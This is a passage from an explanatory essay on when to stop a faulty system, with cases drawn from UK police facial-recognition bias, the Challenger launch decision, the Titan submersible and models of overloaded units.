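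The Home Office received draft findings in March 2024, the minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in *Police* (2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias in September, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then raised the match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed the change a month later. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which covers a later inspection, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024. The two accounts are consistent if the council ordered the change in October and told the chief constables some weeks later.

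### What the police lost by raising the match threshold

The council's documents, which Wilding and Boffey obtained, show why the forces objected. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. With 25,000 searches a month, that meant 10,500 fewer a month that gave police anybody to investigate. According to the documents, the change significantly reduced the bias, but forces complained that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

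The important figure is how many of the lost matches were correct, but neither Wilding and Boffey nor Biometric Update gives it. Inspectors found only that the higher setting had reduced both false and successful matches.

The laboratory's figures allow a rough estimate, assuming that the police moved from 0.80 to 0.90 and that real searches behaved like the test searches. The higher setting would then keep about 93% of the correct matches found at the lower one (91.9/99.0). If all 14 of the possible matches left in every hundred searches were correct, the lower setting would have found about 15 correct ones. So about 41 of the 42 searches in every hundred that no longer returned anything would previously have returned only the wrong people, and the forces would have been complaining mainly about losing false leads.

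But the laboratory's pictures were generally sharp and well posed, while police often search with a blurred frame of security footage. A poor picture of the right person gets a lower score, so a high match threshold may discard many correct matches along with the false ones. The laboratory noted that operators might have to adjust the threshold for image quality. The forces may therefore have been right that they had lost something valuable. They could have checked by rerunning searches from solved cases at both thresholds, since they already knew the right answers.

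Without such a check, a count of possible matches is a poor measure of what would be lost by stopping, because false matches also raise the count. The police also lacked a good measure of the searches' overall value. Two years later, inspectors found that forces generally could not show that facial recognition had improved their performance, Biometric Update reported.

There were other options besides the two settings. In the tests, moving from 0.80 to 0.85 would have reduced correct matches by 1.6 percentage points and cut false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. The database also ran an old version of the software, 5.5 when 5.9 was current, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The supplier, Cognitec, said that upgrades since 5.5 had greatly reduced the bias. Cognitec has an interest in saying so,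 but an upgrade was at least worth testing.

The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which match threshold forces were using after the reversal. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting the software finds the right person, if present, in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, only settings of about 0.80 or lower reach that rate, and the disparity is plain at those settings.

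### The defence, and the checks behind it

The police had a serious argument for the lower setting. A missed match may leave a rapist or burglar free, while a false match is supposed to be caught before police act on it. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks them again, and officers must treat the match as intelligence and find other evidence to support it. Jones said in a second parliamentary answer, in March 2026, that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the "operational imperative to find true matches". A higher setting would also have produced biased results. At 0.90, the software found 97.9% of the Asian people it should have found, 91.3% of the white people and 86.9% of the Black people.

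The laboratory also pointed out that whom police search for can affect who turns up in false matches more than the algorithm does. At 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches with equal numbers of searches for each group, but 9% with searches in proportion to arrests.

Human checks don't catch every false match, so the lower setting can harm people who are wrongly matched as well as take up officers' time. On 8 January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, over a burglary 100 miles away and held him for nearly ten hours, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error* and Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* reports that Thames Valley Police admitted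 to Choudhury that bias in the software may have played a part. The force denied that the arrest was unlawful and said that officers had relied on their own visual comparison after the software returned the match.

The checks have a weakness because the software picks out the most similar faces from 19 million, so a false match will tend to look like the suspect to a person too. An officer's agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than a second independent alarm.

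The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the checks in 2026 and found that less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match, according to its summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers had relied on the software too heavily and taken inappropriate action. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

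After the bias became public, the Home Office said the police had reissued their training and guidance. Yet in a 2026 survey of 779 database users, described by Biometric Update, nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. About a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as legal evidence of identity. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

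Nobody has established how much harm the bias did. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though that was before Choudhury's arrest. When a member of Parliament asked for an estimate of misidentifications, Jones described the safeguards and gave no figure. The inspectorate could not determine with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025), four of the officials who oversee local forces, wrote in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report* that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design". Because audits were so patchy, some harm might also have gone undetected.

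The council heard from the police forces, which bore nearly all the drawbacks of the higher setting. Detectives notice at once when a search comes back empty, but a person whose custody photograph appears in somebody else's investigation usually never finds out and so can't complain. Much of the harm from such matches would fall on people who had no part in the decision.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, might have spoken for them had it known of the bias earlier, but it found out only about a week before its statement of 5 December 2025, more than a year after the police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the office sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

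### Waiting for the replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia, which the laboratory tested and found usable at settings with no statistically significant bias. This strengthens the case for continuing with the current algorithm until the new one is ready, provided the wait is short. In December 2025 the department expected the new algorithm to be in use in 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to roll it out from 2027.

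The inspectorate's report came out the same month and made 16 recommendations, including that a national facial recognition system be in place by December 2027. The campaign group Big Brother Watch responded that police were still using the biased algorithm. The council had lowered the match threshold two years earlier.

When a replacement is always about to arrive, stopping the current system looks wasteful because each delay seems to add only a few more months of risk. But the cost of stopping (C) and the expected loss from continuing (pL) both accrue every day. If pL was greater than C at the start, a delay adds to the expected loss and gives no reason to keep the system running. If C was greater, continuing was right and remains right until something changes. In both cases, the promised date matters less than whether anyone compares C and pL again when it slips.

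### Throwing good money after bad

Money already spent on a system should not affect the decision to stop it, because that money is gone either way. But the people who chose the system may find the spending hard to ignore. Researchers call putting more into a failing course of action that one chose oneself "escalation of commitment".

In Barry Staw's experiment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played the finance chief of a company with two divisions. Some chose which division should receive $10 million for research, and others read that a predecessor had already chosen. All of them then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division average amounts between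 roughly $8 million and $9.5 million. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that the students spent more to prove they had been right.

In *The Trapped Administrator* (1979), Fox and Staw added pressure from above. Commitment to a failing policy was strongest among participants whose imagined job was insecure and whose policy had met resistance at the outset. In this experiment, criticism and job insecurity made participants less careful.

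It is less clear that the students were making a mistake. A division in trouble may be the one that most needs research money, and the experiment had no right answer to judge them by. Bowen (1987) argued in *The Escalation Phenomenon Reconsidered* that feedback in such studies was usually too ambiguous to show that persisting was an error. The effect also doesn't always appear. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) looked for it in marketing decisions and found little sign of it among 365 people in seven comparisons.

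The sunk-cost effect, the pull of money already spent, has held up better. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein and colleagues repeated an older experiment in which people imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. Across 36 samples with more than 6,000 participants, people said they were more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free. The difference was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations. Wang and Keil (2007) pooled 20 experiments in *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* and found a large effect, which was stronger for computing projects than for others. Most of those experiments were about investments, which may explain the larger effect. But journals also tend to prefer striking results, which would inflate any average of published studies.

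*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a broader meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), linked persistence to several factors, including responsibility for the original decision, sunk costs and conflicts between a manager's interests and the organisation's. A manager who refuses to stop a failing system could therefore have any of several reasons, which need different remedies.

Whyte (1986), in *Escalating Commitment to a Course of Action*, proposed an explanation for persisting with failing projects that does not require self-justification. People facing a certain loss often prefer a gamble that might avoid it, and stopping a failing project makes its losses certain. On this account, someone who had no part in the original decision could be just as reluctant to stop if they saw the choice the same way.

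Another explanation is that the manager is acting sensibly in their own interest. Harrison and Harrell (1993) tested this in *Impact of "Adverse Selection" on Managers' Project Evaluation Decisions* and found that participants were more inclined to continue an unpromising project when stopping would hurt them personally and they knew things about it that their superiors did not. The manager with a 4% threshold is in this position, and telling such a manager about sunk costs would achieve little.

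Banks provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks over nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted more write-offs of bad loans. This fits self-justification, because the new managers had not made the loans, but it fits self-interest equally well. A write-off does a new manager little harm, because he or she can blame the losses on a predecessor, but the person who approved the loan would be admitting failure.

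People also sometimes give up too early. In *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), Chip Heath found that people who had set a budget for a project tended to quit once they had spent it, even when the next dollar spent would have earned back more than a dollar.

The calculation with unequal shares is enough to explain the police chiefs' reversal without any of these theories. The forces complained about leads they were losing at the time, not about money they had already spent. Escalation is a more likely explanation when the person deciding whether to stop the system also bought or championed it. Giving the decision to a colleague with no stake in that choice would remove the need for self-justification. But a colleague who would be held responsible for an accident and loses nothing from a shutdown has the opposite bias, and may stop a system that is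 still safer than its fallback.

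## How surviving a fault makes it look safe

The decision to stop a faulty system depends on an estimate of how likely serious harm is, and people tend to lower that estimate each time they run the system without serious harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they regard the departure as normal. The term comes from her study of how NASA decided to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. A fault that engineers had been writing memos about for more than eight years caused the shuttle to break up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

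### The seals on the shuttle's boosters

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The primary ring was meant to hold back the hot gas, and the secondary ring was the backup. According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

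In 1977 a test showed that a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets opened slightly under pressure, though it was designed to close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". NASA used larger sealing rings and thicker shims but kept the joint. In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not work once pressure had built up, so the failure of one primary ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, but officials waived the rule in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

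The boosters fell into the sea after each launch, and engineers took them apart to inspect the rings.

| Flight | What the inspection found | Why the shuttle kept flying |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Nobody raised it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 10th, February 1984 | Two primary rings eroded | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
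| 15th, January 1985 | Soot had got past primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was eroded too | Managers blamed a weak leak test and strengthened it |

At first any damage was a surprise, but by 1984 damage was acceptable up to a limit, with a safety margin of about 5%. After the ring from the 17th flight was found to have lost nearly twice the limit, Marshall imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until the problem was fixed or shown not to recur. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row. Five days before Challenger flew, an entry in NASA's tracking system marked the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake. Thiokol had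 requested the closure while it was still trying to fix the problem. When the commission asked why, the engineer Brian Russell said he had been asked to do it.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, called this way of deciding "a kind of Russian roulette".

But the managers did have technical reasons at each step. Before a flight, technicians pumped air between the rings to check for leaks. At higher pressures the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and hot gas then came through the holes in jets. Thiokol and NASA knew this but kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a ring that didn't seal. The astronaut Sally Ride, also on the commission, told Mulloy that an erosion model that had failed so badly for the nozzle joint on the 17th flight ought to be suspect for the joints between segments too. Mulloy replied that technicians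 had tested that nozzle joint at the lower pressure, while the joints between segments already got the stronger test. Ride's doubt still seems reasonable, but it was a judgement about evidence that no rule settled.

### What 24 safe flights prove

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times and always come back. Suppose each flight has the same probability p of losing the shuttle, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights is then (1 − p)²⁴. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a record that good would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

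(1 − p)²⁴ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

Twenty-four successful flights therefore can't rule out a loss rate of nearly 12%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of successes, which gives 12.5% here. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 flights without a loss.

The 12% figure is only an upper bound on the risk. Over its whole career, the shuttle lost two vehicles in 135 flights, or about 1.5%. At a steady loss rate of 1.5%, a fleet would complete its first 24 flights without a loss about 70% of the time, so a clean record was likely even for a vehicle this dangerous. The record was even weaker evidence that Challenger's final flight would be safe, because the formula treats all flights as alike and none of the previous 24 had been nearly as cold.

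Counting only safe returns also ignores the damage inspectors found, which can be strong evidence of danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound joint comes back with a damaged ring on 5% of flights and never fails, while a flawed one comes back with a damaged ring on 40% and destroys the shuttle on 2%. An engineer initially thinks there is a 10% chance the joint is flawed. If the engineer learns only that the shuttle came back, Bayes' rule lowers this only slightly, to 9.8%. If the engineer also learns that the ring was damaged, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 47%.

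### The night before the launch

On 27 January the overnight forecast was in the low twenties Fahrenheit, well below freezing. The coldest joint on any earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers worried that cold rubber would be too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In bench tests the previous year, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

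The Rogers Commission reconstructed the two telephone conferences that followed. In the first, that afternoon, Thiokol said the launch should wait until noon or later. In the second, which began at 8:45 p.m., its vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. When asked to quantify the danger, the engineer Roger Boisjoly could not. Another participant pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" at the recommendation but said he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it, and that the shuttle might then have to wait until April.

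Thiokol's staff muted the line and talked among themselves for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their evidence again, with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. When Marshall asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke.

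Lund told the commission that in the past Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not.

Nobody could have proved that the cold would make the joints between segments fail. As Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly, five of the six held the next morning, so such a proof would have been wrong about five of the six. Under the stopping threshold, the engineers would have needed to show only that the risk was high enough to justify waiting. With seven lives and a shuttle at stake, a small risk is enough to justify a delay of a few hours. Mulloy's complaint about April was a fair objection to a permanent 53°F rule, but the two sides could have postponed the launch and argued about the rule later.

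The engineers also had better evidence than they presented. That night the participants looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. By the commission's count, joints between segments had shown heat or gas damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about one in 300. There are 35 ways to choose four flights from seven, and 10,626 ways to choose four from 24.

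This overstates the case somewhat, because all four cold flights also came after technicians had raised the leak-test pressure. Of the 15 flights at the higher pressure, six had damage, including all four cold ones. If temperature had no effect, the chance of all four cold flights being among the six damaged would be 15/1,365, or about one in 90. That is still a strong reason to wait for the afternoon.

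### Following the rules, or giving in to pressure

Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, whose conclusions form the basis of Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, argues that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules, not knowingly gambling. On Vaughan's account, the waivers were routine paperwork. NASA's engineering culture required numerical evidence, and by that standard Thiokol's case against launching was weak. It also contradicted what Thiokol had told earlier reviews. Each decision to accept a little more damage looked reasonable compared with the one before it.

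Some of the testimony fits this well. Hardy would not overrule the contractor. Mulloy never told the shuttle programme's top managers about the dispute because he thought nobody had broken a launch criterion and the matter belonged at his level. Boisjoly, who had argued against the decision, still thought managers were entitled to make it.

The commission was harsher, finding that Thiokol's management reversed itself at Marshall's urging, against its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". The Online Ethics Center also says Lund changed his vote under pressure from NASA and Thiokol's management. Mason denied that Hardy's "appalled" remark had made much difference. Thiokol had a commercial reason to give way, since Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might take the contract to a competitor. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later told Retro Report,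 in an interview quoted by Vice, that refusing to sign the launch recommendation was the smartest thing he ever did. Mulloy testified that asking McDonald to sign would have been unusual, because another manager always signed those papers.

Rule-following can't be the whole explanation, because people at Marshall broke an important rule. NASA required project managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, but officials at that level never heard about this one. The commission also saw a habit at Marshall of keeping serious problems inside the centre. The launch director said afterwards that he would not have launched if he had been given the temperature information.

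Vaughan's account is most convincing about the years before January 1986, when no single person had to choose between safety and the schedule, and successive reviews gradually accepted more damage. It is less convincing about the evening before the launch, because by then the engineers had stopped regarding the deviation as normal. They recommended against launching, and the recommendation changed only after NASA, the customer, objected and the engineers' own managers took over. Still, Mulloy would have had no record to cite against them without the earlier flights.

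### Experiments on near misses

A damaged ring on a shuttle that lands safely is a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked participants to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose project failed. The participants included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so professional experience did not remove the effect.

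In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one, students were in charge of a simulated Mars rover that could damage its wheels, and their payoffs depended on their decisions. The Dillon and Tinsley supplement shows that everyone read the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. People who had the near-miss information took more risks.

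Dillon and Tinsley considered whether people with near-miss information were sensibly learning from the rover's survival. They concluded that these people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If so, Bayes' rule can't justify the change in their choices, because their estimates had not changed.

Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes another study by the same researchers, with similar results. People who had been through a near miss chose less insurance than others, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters behaved like the general public.

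But near misses don't always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, set out to explain when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action. According to an article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, they distinguished between seeing a near miss as resilient, meaning the safeguards worked, and seeing it as vulnerable, meaning only luck prevented a disaster. People can see the same event either way. Mulloy saw a backup ring that had sealed, while Boisjoly saw one that hot gas had reached.

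Most of this evidence comes from choices about imaginary situations, and much of the follow-up comes from one group of researchers. NASA's records offer a partial check. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, management researcher Peter Madsen found that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. The shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003 after foam struck it during launch, flew when NASA was recording few near misses. Foam had hit the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches. This is a correlation, and the number of reports depends on both how often near misses happen and how often people record them, but it suggests that managers can change how much attention an organisation pays to near misses.

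### The Titan submersible

Titan was a carbon-fibre submersible that OceanGate used to take paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It imploded on its 88th dive, in June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

Unlike the shuttle's joints, Titan's hull had instruments meant to give a warning during the dive. Acoustic sensors detected the sound of breaking fibres, and strain gauges measured how the hull deformed under pressure. At the end of dive 80, in July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang, which the sensors recorded. On later dives the strain readings no longer followed their earlier pattern. Fox News' *US Coast Guard releases underwater video footage of Titan submersible wreckage* reports that the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), concluded that layers of the carbon fibre had probably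 separated and weakened the hull. The hull suffered more damage, of unknown origin, after dive 82.

OceanGate's own staff interpreted the sensor data, and no outside body had certified the craft or checked their interpretation. According to former staff, Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its metal frame. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists the company's flawed analysis of the data among the main safety issues. The investigators wrote, in a passage quoted by Good Morning America, that because of this flaw OceanGate did not know it needed to take Titan out of service immediately after dive 80. The company also didn't know the hull's original strength, because it had not tested it adequately. Berkemeyer's *Final Titan Report Reveals What Caused Deadly Submersible Implosion* recounts that Canada's Transportation Safety Board later also blamed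 structural defects in the hull.

The monitoring system detected the event, but nobody with the power to stop the dives understood the readings as a reason to stop. Titan then came back from seven more dives. By the same formula as before, seven successes can't rule out a loss rate of 35% per dive. The formula also understates how high the risk could have been, because it assumes the hull was not getting weaker.

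In 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, wrote a report on Titan's safety problems, and the company fired him, according to the US Coast Guard (2025). He filed a whistleblower complaint with the federal workplace-safety agency, the company sued, and he dropped the complaint when the two sides settled. OceanGate's response shows what staff could expect if they disagreed with Rush. Others also warned Rush repeatedly, according to *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* (Deliso, 2025). But Lochridge's objections concerned an earlier hull, so they don't show that anyone inside OceanGate read the 2022 data correctly and was overruled.

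OceanGate had replaced that earlier hull after finding it damaged, so it could stop for a fault it recognised. But its case for continuing was much weaker than NASA's, because nobody depended on trips to the Titanic and the alternative to diving was to stay on the ship. Sea Technology's *USCG Report* notes that the Coast Guard's board of investigation called the deaths preventable.

Titan is also a less clear example of normalisation of deviance than Challenger, because NASA had a standard and relaxed it in small recorded steps, while OceanGate had no independently agreed standard for its hull. At OceanGate, one man both interpreted the warnings and decided whether to dive.

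### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, it is easy to pick out the warnings that mattered. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. According to the AIHA article, near misses look like false alarms to most people until something goes wrong. Michael Weeks, the NASA official who signed the 1983 waiver, told the Rogers Commission that people in the programme considered the boosters one of their smallest worries. William Lucas, who ran Marshall, said he would have taken a different attitude before the launch if he had known what he had since heard in testimony.

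An investigator can reduce the bias by relying on what people wrote at the time. Boisjoly's memo of 31 July 1985 warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if a joint between segments failed in the way the nozzle joint had. A Thiokol manager, Robert Ebeling, opened a report that October with the word "HELP!" Both documents are better evidence than anything either man said after the accident. They went to managers at Thiokol, so they are evidence against those managers but not against the NASA officials who never saw them.

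Another precaution is to ask how many successful flights a proposed rule would have delayed. Thiokol's 53°F limit would have delayed none of the first 24, but only because Thiokol set it at the lowest temperature already flown. A fairer test is to apply the principle behind the limit, never to launch colder than before, to every flight after the first. That would have delayed two launches, the 10th and the 15th, and both flights damaged the rings. Grounding the shuttle when engineers discovered that a primary ring had failed to seal would have been far more disruptive, since six more flights took place before the Challenger disaster and all of them returned safely. There was therefore a respectable argument against grounding the shuttle in the summer of 1985, but it is much harder to find one for refusing to delay Challenger's launch until the afternoon.

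Investigators could also give the records to engineers who don't know the outcome, mixed in with records from flights that had similar warnings but no accident. If the engineers can't pick out the fatal flight, the people who launched it probably couldn't have either, and the problem lies in what the organisation measured. If most of the engineers would have stopped the fatal flight, it is a weak defence to say that the danger was clear only in hindsight.

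## What happens when a unit at its limit is ordered to carry on

A crew or control room near its limit may show no visible damage, unlike the shuttle's O-rings, which engineers could photograph. A crew can cope with more and more work until one further problem arrives, and then stop coping within minutes. This makes an order to carry on hard to judge, because the same order can get one tired crew through a bad night and cause another that is only slightly more tired to fail.

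### Saturation

David Woods, a systems engineer at Ohio State University, has developed a theory of such limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2018) calls a unit's remaining ability to respond if something else happens its "capacity for manoeuvre". This might be a spare doctor, an empty bed or an hour's slack. A unit is saturated when current demands have used up all of this capacity. A ward with ten beds and nine patients, for example, could be treating everyone properly and look efficient, but it couldn't take two people from a car crash.

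The risk of saturation depends on how a unit's remaining capacity compares with the demands of its current and incoming work. A brittle unit collapses soon after demand passes its limit. Graceful extensibility, the opposite of brittleness, is the ability to stretch past the usual limit. An emergency department does this after a disaster when it finds extra staff and changes which patients it treats first.

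The collapse looks sudden because a unit uses its spare capacity to keep its results normal until that capacity runs out. For example, nurses skip their breaks and a supervisor covers a shift, so the patients notice nothing. Woods adds that organisations under pressure to produce can cut this spare capacity without realising what it was for. The earlier signs are in how the unit works, as it takes longer to respond and is still dealing with the last problem when the next one arrives.

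Most of the evidence for the theory comes from case studies in settings such as intensive care units, emergency departments and battlefields. Researchers have also compared the theory with the case of the Fyra, a Dutch and Belgian high-speed train that operators withdrew in January 2013 after less than six weeks in service. They found 21 of the 24 patterns they looked for. But nobody on the project had tracked its capacity for manoeuvre, which still has no accepted measure. The researchers also chose the Fyra because it had failed, so the comparison can't show whether successful projects have the same patterns. A commander can use the theory to identify risks to watch for, but not yet to determine how close a particular unit is to its limit.

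### Why a backlog can run away

In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) built a mathematical model of this kind of collapse. They started from the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife, which killed 583 people. The KLM crew who took off without clearance had faced several ordinary problems that day, including a diversion, a runway too narrow for easy manoeuvring, drifting cloud, garbled messages from the tower and strict limits on their working hours. Rudolph and Repenning argue that the sheer number of such problems can cause a disaster even if the crew knows how to solve each one.

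In one model, interruptions pile up until somebody deals with them, and a bigger pile causes more stress. At first stress makes people work faster, but past a certain point they lose track and make mistakes, so they resolve fewer interruptions per minute. The pile then grows, which adds stress and slows them further.

Rudolph and Repenning simulated an organisation handling a stream of interruptions. When the arrival rate rose by 100% for one minute, the organisation caught up. When it rose by 120% for one minute, the organisation never recovered, even though the rate returned to normal. In another pair of runs, the average rate was the same but varied twice as much in the second. The organisation survived the first run, but in the second it reached its tipping point after more than 50 minutes and collapsed a few minutes later.

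A simpler curve with the same shape shows why. Suppose that a unit with a backlog of I unfinished tasks clears I·exp(−I/10) of them an hour, and that 3 new tasks arrive an hour. The backlog then changes at this rate:

dI/dt = 3 − I·exp(−I/10)

| Backlog | Tasks cleared per hour | Change in backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.64 | +1.36 |
| 5 | 3.03 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 3.68 | −0.68 |
| 15 | 3.35 | −0.35 |
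| 18 | 2.98 | +0.02 |
| 20 | 2.71 | +0.29 |
| 30 | 1.49 | +1.51 |

The unit works fastest with a backlog of 10, when it clears 10/e, or about 3.7, tasks an hour. Only 3 arrive each hour, so it can usually keep up. The backlog settles at about 4.9, where the unit clears exactly 3 tasks an hour, and returns there after a small disturbance. But once the backlog passes about 17.8, tasks arrive faster than the unit clears them. A manager who compares only the top clearing rate with the arrival rate will miss this limit. A burst of 12 extra tasks lifts the backlog from 4.9 to 16.9, and the unit recovers, but a burst of 14 lifts it to 18.9, and from there it grows without limit even if no other burst comes.

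Suppose a commander now orders the unit to carry on, taking 3 new tasks an hour as before. With a backlog of 15, the unit clears 3.35 an hour and slowly catches up. With a backlog of 20, it clears only 2.71 and falls further behind, but at first by only about one task every three and a half hours, so the commander may not notice the difference. Experience doesn't help much either. Rudolph and Repenning point out that people below the tipping point learn that a little more effort always gets them through, which is true only until they pass it.

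Shedding load works both before and after a unit passes its tipping point. If the commander sends all new work elsewhere, a unit with a backlog of 20 gets back to the tipping point of 17.8 in about 46 minutes. A longer pause would be wiser, since one extra task could then push the unit over again. Dropping three tasks that can wait would cut the backlog to 17 immediately.

By this arithmetic, extra effort can help at a backlog of 20, where a unit would just keep up if it could work 11% faster. At a backlog of 30 it would have to work twice as fast, when it has already slowed down because its people are overloaded. A commander can send the unit less work, but ordering it to carry on won't make its people less confused. Reinforcements raise the clearing rate, though Rudolph and Repenning note that a bigger team also has to spend more time coordinating.

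As the routine load rises, the burst of extra tasks this unit can absorb shrinks quickly. It can absorb a burst of about 23 tasks when 2 new tasks arrive an hour, about 13 when 3 arrive, and only about 6 when 3.5 arrive. A manager who raises the load from 3 to 3.5 tasks an hour therefore roughly halves the burst the unit can survive, even if it seemed to be managing before.

Shedding load can be expensive. One night, five planes were approaching an aircraft carrier to land, three of them with mechanical trouble. The ship eventually sent the plane in the worst condition to an airfield on land, but it ran out of fuel and its pilots ejected, unhurt. The loss cost at least $38 million. Earlier researchers described the night as a failure. Rudolph and Repenning think the diversion may have prevented a worse failure, since the other planes landed safely, but nobody can know what would have happened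 if all five had stayed.

Rudolph and Repenning's model depends heavily on the claim that stress first helps and then harms performance. The claim goes back to experiments published in 1908, in which mice ran through a maze and received electric shocks. Psychologists dispute how widely the claim applies. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for problems that people must solve within minutes or a few hours, but acknowledge that studies of strain lasting weeks or months often fail to find the pattern. They also suggest watching for a growing backlog that people clear faster at first and then more slowly, but say this warning sign still needs testing.

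### The Seventh Fleet

The US Navy's Seventh Fleet operates from Japan and patrols the western Pacific. In 2017 two of its destroyers collided with merchant ships. Seven sailors died aboard the USS Fitzgerald in June, and ten aboard the USS John S. McCain in August. The repairs would probably cost more than $500 million, according to the Hudson Institute's *What we learned from the Navy's collision inquiries*.

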